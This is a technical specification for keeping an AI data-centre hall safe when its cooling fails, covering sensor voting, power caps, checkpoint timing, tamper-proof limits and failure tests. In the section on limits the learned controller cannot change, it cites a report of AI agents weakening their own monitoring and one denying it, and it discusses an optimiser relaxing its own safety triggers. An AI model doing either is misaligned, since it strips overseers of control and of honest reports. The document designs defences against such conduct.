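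The drawback is that the hall shuts down needlessly if the monitor breaks while the cooling is fine. A person in the hall can prevent this by reading an ordinary thermometer and turning a key that stops the timer.

Sensors that read too high cause a different problem. If one sensor could trigger the shutdown alone, and each of three gave a false alarm once in ten years, the hall would stop without cause about once every three years. The specification therefore requires two of the three to agree. Suppose a faulty sensor stays in place for a day before staff replace it. The rate at which a second one fails during that day is

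6 × 0.1² × (1/365) ≈ 0.00016 per year

or once in about 6,000 years if the faults are independent. They may not be. A technician who calibrates all three with the same faulty instrument shifts them together, and this is likelier than the calculation suggests. Calibrating them on different days with different instruments is a cheap precaution. A reading that stays perfectly flat while the fans are off should also raise an alarm, since the air must be warming.

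**If the cap does not engage**, the hall stays at full power and reaches 30 °C after 4 min 10 s. The training servers are off two minutes later, by which time the extra checkpoint has finished. If the orderly shutdown also fails, perhaps because it uses the same management controllers as the cap, the thermostats cut the power at 8 min 20 s, just over four minutes before the limit.

A partial failure is harder to notice. The cap must cut the training servers' power from 900 kW to 400 kW, and not every server can go that low. In Meta's test of Dimmer, power fell by only about 7%. With a 7% cut, this hall would reach its limit after 13.4 minutes instead of 24, less than a minute later than with no cap. The specification therefore requires a power reading at each row's panel 30 seconds after the cap. If the total hasn't dropped below 600 kW, the training servers start shutting down when the checkpoint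 is complete or at two minutes, whichever comes first.

*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) adds that power capping and thermal throttling act on filtered measurements and so miss the worst brief peaks. These peaks hardly affect the temperature of a hall that takes minutes to warm, but they matter for the electrical supply, so the operator needs a different test to show that the cap protects the breakers.

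If the training job fails to save a checkpoint after the cooling stops, it may retry until the air reaches 30 °C. At half power that leaves more than five minutes, enough for several attempts. If they all fail, the job restarts from its last regular checkpoint, which may already have been 20 minutes old when the cooling stopped. At full speed, 720 GPUs do 240 GPU-hours of work in that time. Losing that work is a small loss compared with overheating the GPUs, so no save may delay a shutdown.

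Removing assumptions one at a time misses faults with a common cause. If the cap travels over the same management network as the checkpoint request, one broken switch stops both. The hall then shuts down from full power, with an old checkpoint. The specification therefore sends the cap to each rack on a separate wire, and the operator has to check that the wire really is separate.

### Limits the learned controller cannot change

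The learned controller may read the triggers and limits, but it must not be able to change them. Every relaxed limit lets an energy-saving optimiser save more. If the controller could write to the 28 °C trigger, a bug, a bad retraining run or successful trial and error could raise it to 33 °C. The energy figures would improve, and nobody would see the harm until the cooling failed. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases, reported by OpenAI in October 2026, in which AI agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring, and one then falsely denied it.

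Indirect ways for the agent to affect the safety system are easier to overlook. If an engineer defines the trigger as "three degrees above the setpoint" and the agent raises the setpoint from 25 °C to 28 °C, which is part of its normal job, the trigger moves to 31 °C. Triggers should therefore be absolute temperatures. The agent also shouldn't be able to recalibrate a safety sensor, produce the monitor's pulse or restart the ten-minute timer.

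The hall's limits are stored in devices that accept changes only through a key switch on the front panel. Two people must approve each change, and the affected safe state must then be tested. The agent may request maximum cooling before the trigger would, because the only downside is higher energy use. It must not be able to order a shutdown, because an agent with a faulty model could repeatedly shut down the hall unnecessarily.

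A fixed limit can't adapt when the operator installs hardier servers or the season changes, so a person has to review it. Once a year is probably often enough, with an extra review whenever the hall's equipment changes.

### Testing with the controllers disabled

The operator should start with the heat capacity, because every duration in the specification depends on it. *Characterization of Transient Air Temperatures in a Data Center Following Chiller Failure* estimated a working data centre's heat capacity from an energy balance after a chiller pump failed. It would be more convenient to run a deliberate test by stopping the cooling for three minutes at full load. The air should warm by 3.6 °C. If it warms by 6 °C, the heat capacity is only 30 MJ per degree, and the time budget shrinks by 40%.

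The test also shows how the air temperature rises over time. If the air warmed by 6.3 °C in the first minute, as in Lin and colleagues' simulation, it would pass 30 °C before the extra checkpoint finished, and the operator would have to choose new triggers.

Simulation can't replace these tests. Zhang and colleagues, who built the DCVerse digital twin, write that data centres generally take readings and adjust settings at intervals of minutes, but four of the seven events in the timeline happen within the first two minutes. A twin built from such readings also has no data on what a locked PLC does.

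Naug and colleagues propose introducing a learned controller in stages. After simulation and tests with real control hardware, it runs in "shadow mode", where it makes decisions that nobody carries out, and then controls a non-critical part of the plant under supervision. This is a sensible way to test its decisions, but shadow mode can't test the safe state because a crash there doesn't affect the plant. The operator has to test the safe state when the controller is running real equipment, and again whenever the revert path changes.

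The tests should make the PLCs fail in several ways. Staff can unplug the network cable, cut the PLC's power, freeze its program and flood it with messages. A default that works when the cable is out may not work in the other three cases, as Tokyo showed. Staff should flood one PLC on an isolated network before they try the flood test in the hall.

Once a year, staff disable the learned controller, its fallback and the human override at the same time, with the computers at a quarter of full load. The hall then warms by 0.3 °C a minute and would take 50 minutes to reach its limit, so staff have time to stop the test if something goes wrong. A test at low load doesn't prove that the chillers can restart under a full heat load or that the breakers can interrupt full current. Those need separate tests, ideally before the hall opens.

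### Recording what remains unspecified

This specification will still leave some behaviour undefined, partly because of gaps in what is known about liquid cooling. ASHRAE wrote in 2025 that nobody had published data on how fast the liquid may safely warm after a failure. An operator who adds liquid-cooled racks to this hall will need tests or figures from the manufacturer to fill in the transition times.

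The operator should record each gap in enough detail for someone to decide what to do about it. StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 Flags Four Ways Direct-to-Chip Cooling Loops Go Wrong* describes a recent ASHRAE checklist for liquid-cooling loops that lists, for each risk, what to verify, what evidence is acceptable and why it matters. The operator's record of each gap also needs an interim rule, an owner and a date.

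| Open item | Rule until it closes | Evidence that closes it | Owner and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a PLC does in a message flood | Assume that it locks up with the fans off | Flood test on a spare PLC | Controls engineer, end of January |
| Lowest power the training servers can reach | Count on a 7% cut, not 50% | Panel reading after every firmware update | Head of computing, end of January |
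| Warming in the first minute | Assume a jump of 6.3 °C | Three-minute cooling test | Facilities manager, end of February |
| A leak while the hall is overheating | Cut the row's power, then close the valve | Test with both faults present | Facilities manager, end of March |
| Time budget for liquid-cooled racks | Install none | Test of the chosen rack with its pump stopped | Head of computing, before purchase |

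The rule in the second column should be based on the worst case the operator considers credible. An operator who counts on a 7% cut, for example, can't wait for chillers that take 12 minutes to restart and has to shut the training servers down earlier. If the evidence hasn't arrived by its due date, the rule stays in force. The delay then wastes training time or energy, which gives the owner a reason to run the test.
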